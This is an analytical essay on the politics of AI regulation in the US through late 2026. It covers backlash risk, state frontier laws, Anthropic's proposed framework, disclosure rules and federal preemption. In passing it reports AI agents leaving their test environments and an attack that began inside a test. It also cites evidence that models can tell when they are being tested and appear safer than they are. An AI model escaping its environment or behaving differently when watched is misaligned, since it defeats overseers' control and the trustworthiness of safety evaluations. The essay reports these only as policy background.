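Most of the cases people cite became famous because they met a backlash, which makes backlash look more common than it is. Suppose legislators pass 100 AI laws and five provoke a backlash. If newspapers cover those five and only five others, half the laws a reader has heard of will have provoked a backlash, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

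A fairer estimate starts from all the AI laws that American states enacted, which MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* puts at 99 in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Most of the 2025 laws imposed no duties on ordinary businesses. They included 67 on deepfakes, 22 that bound only government bodies, and 27 that required nothing of anybody, such as laws setting up study groups. The other 28 imposed duties on private developers or users of AI, and these are the ones that could have made the enemies Amodei had in mind.

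Most of the 28 laws cover a single industry or use. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists, for example, a Nebraska law that forbids health insurers to refuse treatment solely because of an algorithm's output, and a Maine law against chatbots that pass for human in commerce. It also lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act. MultiState did not record how many of these laws met organised opposition, and a law can attract little attention for a year before somebody sues. Still, if broad campaigns for repeal had followed many of them, legislators would probably have become more reluctant to pass others.

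State legislatures did not become much more reluctant to pass AI laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply in proportion, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of this fall, but he found no clear difference in party control between the states that had acted and those that had not.

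Broad laws like Colorado's have fared much worse. State legislators introduced about a dozen similar bills in 2025 and enacted none, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. So the chance of a backlash depends heavily on the kind of law. Legislators also remove provocative provisions before a vote, as they did in Texas, which makes the laws that pass look less likely to cause a backlash than the original bills.

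An early law can also make the next one easier to pass. In 2025 California and New York each enacted a law on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. The laws required operators to tell people that they were not talking to a human and to address risks such as self-harm. By July 2026 another 14 states had enacted chatbot laws, most of which built on those two. Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of the 14. Worry about children might have produced many of these laws anyway, and Trump's December order had said that Congress should leave child safety laws alone. But the first two laws did not turn other legislators against regulating chatbots.

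### When the risk of backlash is worth taking

A simple calculation can show how much these facts matter. It is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. Count the value of an adequate later safety rule as 1, and let

- w be the chance of getting that rule if lawmakers wait;
- a be the chance of getting it after an early rule that people accept;
- c be the chance of getting it after an early rule that provokes a backlash, where c is lower than a;
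- p be the chance that the early rule provokes a backlash;
- g be the early rule's expected direct benefit, as a share of the later rule's value.

Waiting is then worth w, and acting early is worth g + (1 − p)a + pc. Acting early is better if the second amount is larger, which means

p < (g + a − w) / (a − c).

The right-hand side is the highest risk of backlash that a supporter of the later rule should accept. In the three cases below, c is 0.35 and g is 0.02. The low value of g represents an early rule that prevents little harm because the AI models it covers are still weak.

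| Assumption about politics | w | a | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted early rule helps the later one | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.17 / 0.30 = 0.57 |
| An accepted early rule makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.13 |
| Opponents organise anyway while lawmakers wait | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80 |

If an accepted early rule makes no difference to the later one, the loss from a backlash is 0.15 and the gain from acting early is only 0.02. Lawmakers should then wait unless the risk of backlash is below about one in seven. If an accepted early rule helps the later one, perhaps by training officials or giving other states a text to copy, lawmakers can accept a backlash risk of more than one in two.

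Changing w has the largest effect. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.40, with everything else the same, raises the acceptable risk from 0.13 to 0.80. Two people could therefore agree about how likely a bill is to provoke a backlash and still disagree about whether to pass it, if only one of them thinks the opposition would have formed anyway.

If the White House's hostility to Fiefia's bill is a sign that frontier bills provoke opposition, which raises p, then w should also fall below 0.50, because the same White House would presumably fight a bill that arrives after a delay. Changing only p would blame the early rule for hostility it did not cause.

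The result also depends on how bad the backlash is. If it led to a long federal ban on state safety laws, c might be 0.10. The acceptable risks would then fall to 0.31, 0.05 and 0.30, so even a person who expects opponents to organise anyway should hesitate to act early. A mild backlash would raise the acceptable risks. With the original numbers, acting early is better even if a backlash is certain, as long as w is below 0.37.

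The direct benefit matters most when the choices are otherwise similar. If dangerous models arrived sooner than expected and g were 0.05, the limit in the second case would rise from 0.13 to 0.33. A supporter of early rules who expects danger soon can therefore assume less about politics than one who expects it in ten years.

The calculation treats the later rule as either adequate or inadequate, although legislators usually weaken a rule rather than reject it outright. It also assumes that an early rule can only help or hinder a later one, but the early rule might be good enough to make the later one unnecessary.

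### Taking the law on offer

Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, argued in effect that w was low. He thought critics should reject a bill on catastrophic risk only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect a legislature to offer it. He saw little chance that Congress would do so under Trump, who could be followed by eight years of Vance. Salib considered even four years a very long time in AI, since language models had gone from being useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in about that time.

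He also thought an early mistake would be easy to correct. No state had yet enacted a law against catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not create a patchwork, and other states could copy it. If conflicting or badly written state laws did multiply, Congress could preempt them then.

Much of Salib's argument has held up. By December 2026 Congress had still passed no frontier safety law, and New York and Illinois had built on California's. But Salib underestimated Republican interest, since Obernolte was sponsoring a federal bill about a year later.

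Someone who fears a backlash has two good answers. The first is that Congress may use preemption to remove the frontier laws Salib wanted to keep and leave in place the ones he would call badly written, as the June 2026 draft showed. Salib treats preemption as a way to repair bad state laws.

The second answer is that Salib was defending two unusually narrow bills. He described the average AI bill as horrible, so his advice to accept what is on offer would not cover most of the bills legislators propose. Supporters of Colorado's original Act could have made the same argument for accepting it in 2024. His case works best for bills with a low p, which a moderate believer in the backlash argument would accept anyway.

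### Asking for too much on purpose

Some people think an excessive first demand helps the next one by making it look moderate. On this view, SB 1047 helped SB 53 by giving Newsom and the companies something worse to compare it with. Researchers who study protest movements call this a positive radical flank effect. If it also applied to laws, a backlash against the first bill might raise the chance of the second passing, and c could be higher than w.

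*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the second experiment, participants first read about a climate group. Some read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group's methods also varied, from peaceful marches to damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

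| First group's methods | Support for the second group after a moderate demand | Support for the second group after a radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Violent | 73.5 | 72.8 |

One group's violent methods raised support for the moderate group by about four points on average and made the moderate group seem less radical. Extreme demands had no significant effect. The first experiment, on animal rights, had a similar result for support, but extreme demands made people identify slightly more with the moderate group.

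In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used fake newspaper articles to study reactions to protests against fracking in the United States and against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university. People again felt closer to the moderate protesters when there was a radical group to compare them with, though the strength of their support depended on how much they already sympathised with the cause.

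This evidence offers little help to a legislator who wants to overreach on purpose. Extreme demands failed to raise support in the experiments, and a bill with perjury penalties is an extreme demand pursued by ordinary methods. The moderate group in the experiments was also a separate organisation, whereas Wiener sponsored both California bills, so opponents could easily have treated the second as a new attempt at the first.

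The experiments do not support the backlash argument either. If one group's excesses discredited its whole cause, the moderate group should have lost support, but it did not. People who had read about violence were also no less supportive of climate policies in general.

However, participants read the two descriptions within minutes of each other, and Simpson and colleagues warn that this may favour contrast. After a longer gap, people might remember only that climate activists are violent and assume the same of the next group they hear about. In real campaigns, opponents also try to tie moderates to radicals, which no one did in the experiments. The participants were members of the public, while most opposition to AI bills has come from companies and politicians, who remember last year's bill well.

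Companies may have accepted SB 53 mainly to avoid another fight over audits, rather than because it looked mild next to the earlier demand for them. If so, they were bargaining, and the earlier demand could have had this effect only if it had a real chance of becoming law.

### Rules written after a disaster

Waiting can also lead to a bad rule, because legislators who have nothing in place when a disaster happens may pass the first bill that looks decisive. The AI Kill Switch Act is a small example of what a quick response can miss. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

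*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would require the developers it covers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside "structured testing". If a court read those limits strictly, the bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack that inspired it, because the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

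Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran probably began drafting before the disclosure and did not rework the definitions to fit it. The FRONTIER Act, from the same month, would cover models that a developer uses only internally, and its sponsors had state laws and an earlier draft to build on.

On the other side, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, so Congress has had four months to correct the definitions and can take longer. A frightening event also brings a sponsor information and allies they would not otherwise have, and this bill had a Republican co-sponsor from the start. Legislators can hurry without a disaster, as Colorado's did when they passed their Act in four weeks. An early law would also not necessarily stop legislators from adding a hasty one later.

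The larger problem with waiting is that a better political moment for the later rule may come only after the harm the rule was meant to prevent. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, a lawyers' assessment of the new Congress written for companies, says that comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach without a major AI incident.

### Whether demand returned in 2026

Some people expect unregulated AI to provoke a backlash in favour of rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that people would demand oversight as harms accumulated, as they had with cars, television and the internet. This would favour waiting, because w would rise with time. Events in 2026 that could have prompted such a backlash included the spring's findings about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the agents that left their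 test environments in the summer.

American voters already wanted AI rules before the summer's incidents. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters taken from 15 to 18 May, after the Mythos findings, 77 per cent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that voters also preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation by 80 per cent to 19.

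Polls in the autumn found similar majorities:

- 86 per cent of people supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026);
- 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, in a Harvard and Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026);
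- 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about 80 per cent considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The pollsters asked different questions in May and in the autumn, so these figures cannot show how much the incidents added to demand. Demand had never gone away. Most Californians favoured SB 1047 even during the fight over it.

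It is less clear what people meant by regulation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) makes clear that the standards in the Quinnipiac poll would be compulsory, so that poll is good evidence of support for binding rules. The agency in the Harris poll is harder to interpret, and an agency with general powers could unite its opponents as the FTC did.

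The companies' position changed more than the public's. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed a state bill that required audits, but two years later both signed an accord that promised them. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October some leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Some business leaders outside the AI industry also supported regulation. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from one such group, the Leadership Now Project, for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. However, the accord's signatories could still hope that it would make a law less urgent.

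*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were also negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Similar provisions had been lost with SB 1047, but its defeat did not stop senators from considering either idea. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, however. Brennen notes that by July the Trump administration, which opposed state frontier rules, had itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

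After the midterms, leading House Democrats asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

Not all of this was a response to the incidents. Illinois legislators had passed their audit requirement by early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* had already described legislators paying more attention to frontier models after the first laws on them, as one would expect if an accepted early rule helps later ones. But the effect on enacted laws was small. A handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, and Brennen expected only Illinois to enact one.

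Public anger may also lead to rules that do not address frontier AI safety. In November voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures may protect people from higher electricity bills, but they do not require developers to test their models. Waiting for public concern to produce a frontier safety rule therefore also means relying on legislators to direct that concern towards frontier models.

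Congress had passed no binding rule on frontier AI by early December. In mid-September, soon after the summer's incidents, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that a few senators were still trying but that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone.

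The Democrats' victory improves the odds only somewhat. According to National Law Review, the remaining obstacles are Trump's veto until January 2029, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and the approaching 2028 election. Democrats also disagree about whether AI companies should follow technical standards or need a federal charter, as banks do. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

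A carefully written bill would face these obstacles as much as a clumsy one, and most of them have nothing to do with earlier AI rules. The veto is a partial exception, because Trump has cited Colorado's law as a reason to oppose state regulation, but he promised to cancel Biden's order before Colorado passed that law.

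## Ways of writing rules that provoke less opposition

Lawmakers decide whom a rule applies to, what it requires and when it takes effect, and each decision affects how many people have a reason to fight it. Careful drafting cannot remove a presidential veto, however, and most concessions to opponents give up some protection.

In his 2019 article, Patashnik offered eight strategies for limiting backlash against laws whose beneficiaries are scattered or badly organised. Several of them suit AI rules:

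- consider the likely backlash while designing the law;
- let a programme become established before making it more ambitious;
- notice when a law threatens a group's identity or status as well as its money;
- divide the interests of opponents so that they do not combine;
- win over some politicians from the other party.

He was thinking mainly of programmes for consumers and poorer Americans, and he expected these strategies to improve the odds without removing opposition altogether.

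### Exempting companies that pose little danger

Exempting small companies removes an ordinary start-up's main reason to oppose the law. It also divides the industry, leaving large developers to fight the law alone. The drawback is that a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four ways of deciding which developers a law should cover.

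| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Revenue or number of staff | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Predicts danger poorly, and falls as methods improve |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust |
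| The model's effects | Number of business users | After release | Developers of open models often cannot count their users |

They advised lawmakers to choose the measure that fits the rule's purpose. Revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while a law against misuse should be based on what a model can do. They warned against ordinary measures of company size, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a very influential model. They thought compute should serve at most as a low-effort first filter.

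Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* when he vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 three months after the report was finished. The new law's main duties depend on training compute and developer revenue. These measures are easy to calculate and reassure start-ups, but the report described tests of a model's capabilities and effects as more promising for safety.

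The compute threshold may also cover very few models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 is probably larger, because Epoch relies on estimates and Anthropic, which made none of the three, considers itself covered by SB 53.

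Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that some start-ups deny that the exemptions protect them and still expect higher compliance costs. He urges lawmakers to study what companies actually experience, but gives no figures. Such costs are plausible, since a large developer can raise its prices to pay for compliance, and a start-up's customers may ask for the same safety documents that the law requires from bigger rivals. But these costs would be indirect and probably small compared with the cost of an audit. Start-ups can therefore still object that a law affects them, even if an exemption means it does not bind them.

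### The California report's case for disclosure

Companies often object that nobody knows which precautions work. A transparency law largely avoids this objection, because it lets companies choose their own precautions and requires them to say what they chose. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this approach, which they called "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. They advised California to:

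- make developers publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing, and the use of their models;
- protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who test models in the public interest;
- have independent experts check what companies claim;
- collect reports of harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a narrow list of harms;
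- let officials revise thresholds, including what the thresholds measure.

Part of their evidence was a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the effects of models after release. They also argued that disclosure would cost companies little, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

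The rest of the evidence was historical. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in private research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming well, but the company called such predictions speculative. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's program got out of his control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Many of the network's weaknesses remained after it became commercial.

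In all three cases, regulation came too late or required too little. The report also gives three short examples of rules that worked, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. None of the six examples is a rule that failed because it came too early or covered too much, so they support early action but don't test the risk of backlash. Seat belts come closest to testing it. In 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws making them compulsory, and today hardly anyone objects, so opposition to a safety rule can fade once people are used to it.

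Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some critics noted that none of the cases was a policy failure. Others thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues kept both cases in the final version but denied suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

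Critics also pointed out that outside evaluators lacked common standards, that the draft did not define a reportable incident, and that California might not have the expertise to regulate AI. In response, the revised version emphasizes starting with a narrow list of incidents more than the draft did, though it leaves the list to lawmakers. It also criticizes compute thresholds more strongly and adds a discussion of free speech. American courts are more likely to accept compulsory disclosure of plain facts than of opinions, which is another reason to keep disclosure rules simple.

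Another criticism is that disclosure can replace change, which some scholars call "transparency washing". To address this, the report proposed making the information public, so that journalists and researchers could use it, and planning in advance how governments would act on it.

### Why Anthropic wanted transparency first

A month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* asked governments to act within 18 months and named three requirements for a law. It should make companies publish their safety policies and test results, with some way of checking them. It should also reward good policies over weak ones, and be simple and free of unnecessary burdens.

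Anthropic repeated its earlier warning about pointless rules, but it also warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". Its fear of bad rules was therefore a reason to act soon as well as to ask for less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 while acknowledging gaps in the bill. It said that the compute threshold might miss powerful models, that developers should disclose more about their tests, and that regulators needed the power to update the rules.

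Amodei explained the order of these steps in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know exactly what form they would take or how best to test for them, and few policymakers wanted strict rules. Transparency laws were possible then, and they would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write more precise rules later.

His best example came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that requires stronger precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, some that hardly mattered could end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while the list did not cover some of the biggest risks. Anthropic had seen this problem several times. It could rewrite its own policy, but changing a law would be much harder for legislators.

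Amodei gives no breakdown of the 95 per cent, so it is better to treat the figure as an impression than as a measurement. The example is still persuasive because Anthropic chose these requirements itself and understood the technology as well as anyone. If its own experts wrote rules that missed the main risks, legislators probably would too.

### The binding tests Amodei now proposes

Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear by June 2026, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be to computer security. He expected biological risks to follow soon. He also described a public backlash against leaving AI unregulated, which he thought had made policymakers unusually willing to act. In 2024 he had predicted a consensus in the opposite direction.

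He compared the rules he wanted with those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those developers would have to:

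- test their models for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
- publish a report on these risks at least every six months;
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and the unredacted report;
- let the evaluator publish any disagreement with their conclusions;
- report serious incidents within 15 days.

Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The framework lists ways to limit that power. One option would require the agency to go to court. Another would let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

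Such limits would make it harder for opponents to portray the agency as critics portrayed the FTC in the 1970s, when the FTC could act against almost anything it considered unfair. But under the strictest version, the agency could not block a model it thought dangerous if a qualified evaluator had properly reviewed the model and missed the problem.

Anthropic has a large commercial interest in these rules. It sells models that they would cover, and The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) notes that it had filed at the start of June to sell shares to the public. A law that requires what the company already does costs it little and stops competitors from saving money by doing less. Compulsory tests could delay its releases, but they might also reassure customers and be harder for a smaller rival to afford.

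The company also had reason to prefer a narrow legal power to improvised government action. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. Amodei's argument could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for support from people who do not share them. The California report offers some support for disclosure, but much less for a power to block models.

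### Starting duties at the right time

Another way to reduce opposition, suggested by Anthropic's voluntary policy, is to impose the heaviest duties only on models that have shown dangerous abilities. Developers of harmless models would then have little to object to. But such a law depends on tests for those abilities, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model might seem safer in a test than in use. They also cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and widespread inaction followed. A law triggered by a model's abilities therefore needs outside testers, which brings back part of the burden it was supposed to avoid.

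Europe's technical standards came late, which suggests that duties should start only once companies have the standards they need, as the European Commission proposed in 2025. This removes the fair complaint that companies must comply without standards, but a slow standards committee could then delay the protection, so such a law also needs a final deadline.

Anthropic's framework partly repeats the European mistake. It would require independent evaluations within six months of a law's passage, even though, by its own account, a mature group of evaluators does not yet exist. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers go without an outside evaluator if they cannot find a suitable one. This exception avoids an impossible demand, but it also gives developers some reason not to search thoroughly.

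A deadline for the regulator can ease fears of long queues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late. The institute objects that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's staffing. It also says that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

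### Expiry dates and early beneficiaries

An expiry clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, addresses the fear that a bad rule will last forever. Frazier recommends such clauses because many state laws include no way to find out whether they work. His example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Users might learn to ignore the reminders, along with more important notices. If legislators had to renew the law to keep it, they would have an occasion to check whether the reminders work.

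The drawback of requiring renewal is that supporters must win repeatedly, while opponents only have to prevent a vote. If a law had an 80 per cent chance of passing each renewal, its chance of surviving three would be 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent. A law against rare catastrophes is especially likely to lapse, because years without a disaster can make it look unnecessary. Compulsory reviews are a safer choice for such a law. Anthropic proposes that an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules should cover. A review can correct mistakes without ending the law, but legislators can ignore it.

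Lawmakers can also give specific groups an early reason to defend the law. Whistleblower protections help employees, and CalCompute would give researchers cheap public computing if California funds it. A legal shield for independent testers would also have supporters, since more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking companies for one. However, these groups are all small, and public computing costs money without directly making any frontier model safer.

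Lawmakers could please the most influential group, AI developers, by shielding compliant companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework rejects this and would leave ordinary claims under state law intact. A liability shield might well win more corporate support than any other concession, but it would harm injured people by limiting their ability to sue.

### Whether weak rules keep out stronger ones

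Critics on the other side worry that mild rules do too little and prevent better ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that a federal transparency law could be as harmful as no law if it stopped states from going further. The three, who run the AI Now Institute or lead its policy work, support disclosure but also want bans on the worst uses and testing before release.

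Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington State then passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that made audits optional and let police keep using the technology. Brennan and colleagues do not show that legislators would otherwise have passed a ban, so the example is only suggestive.

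Tobacco is a stronger precedent, because in the 1960s Congress required a mild cigarette warning and barred states from setting stricter rules. Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies lobbied for that warning and against tougher ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones.

State AI laws have not blocked stricter ones so far. Illinois required audits after California had settled for disclosure, and nothing in California's law prevented it. A mild law can still reduce demand for a stricter one, but a legal ban is a much stronger obstacle. The danger therefore comes mostly from preemption, and Anthropic now accepts much of this criticism. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Under Anthropic's framework, the federal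 law would have to be as strong as the company's own proposals, and it would override only state rules on the same frontier duties.

### Designs that win votes and designs that reduce risk

Careful design helped frontier bills pass. CSIS compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules and found that the most demanding failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Legislators writing the newer bills left out the shutdown requirement that had caused so much trouble for SB 1047. In California, they added compulsory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote.

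In Washington, both the June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act would have overridden these laws, despite their modest design, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The design choices therefore reduced opposition from governors and some companies, but much less from people who wanted states to stay out of AI regulation.

Some of the choices that win votes do little to reduce risk. Exempting small companies makes a bill easier to pass, but its effect on safety is at best neutral. Legislators in California and New York gave up independent evaluation, which is more likely to catch a dangerous model. Whistleblower protection comes closest to both winning votes and reducing risk, since CSIS considers it cheap and highly effective, but New York's legislators still removed it from the RAISE Act.

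The provisions with the widest support mostly require companies to write, publish and follow safety plans. CSIS calls them the "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough. It cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities that could aid large-scale biological or cyber attacks. The index predates the state laws taking effect, so it is not evidence that they failed. But if the laws mainly require what companies already do, the first published plans may reveal poor precautions without improving them.
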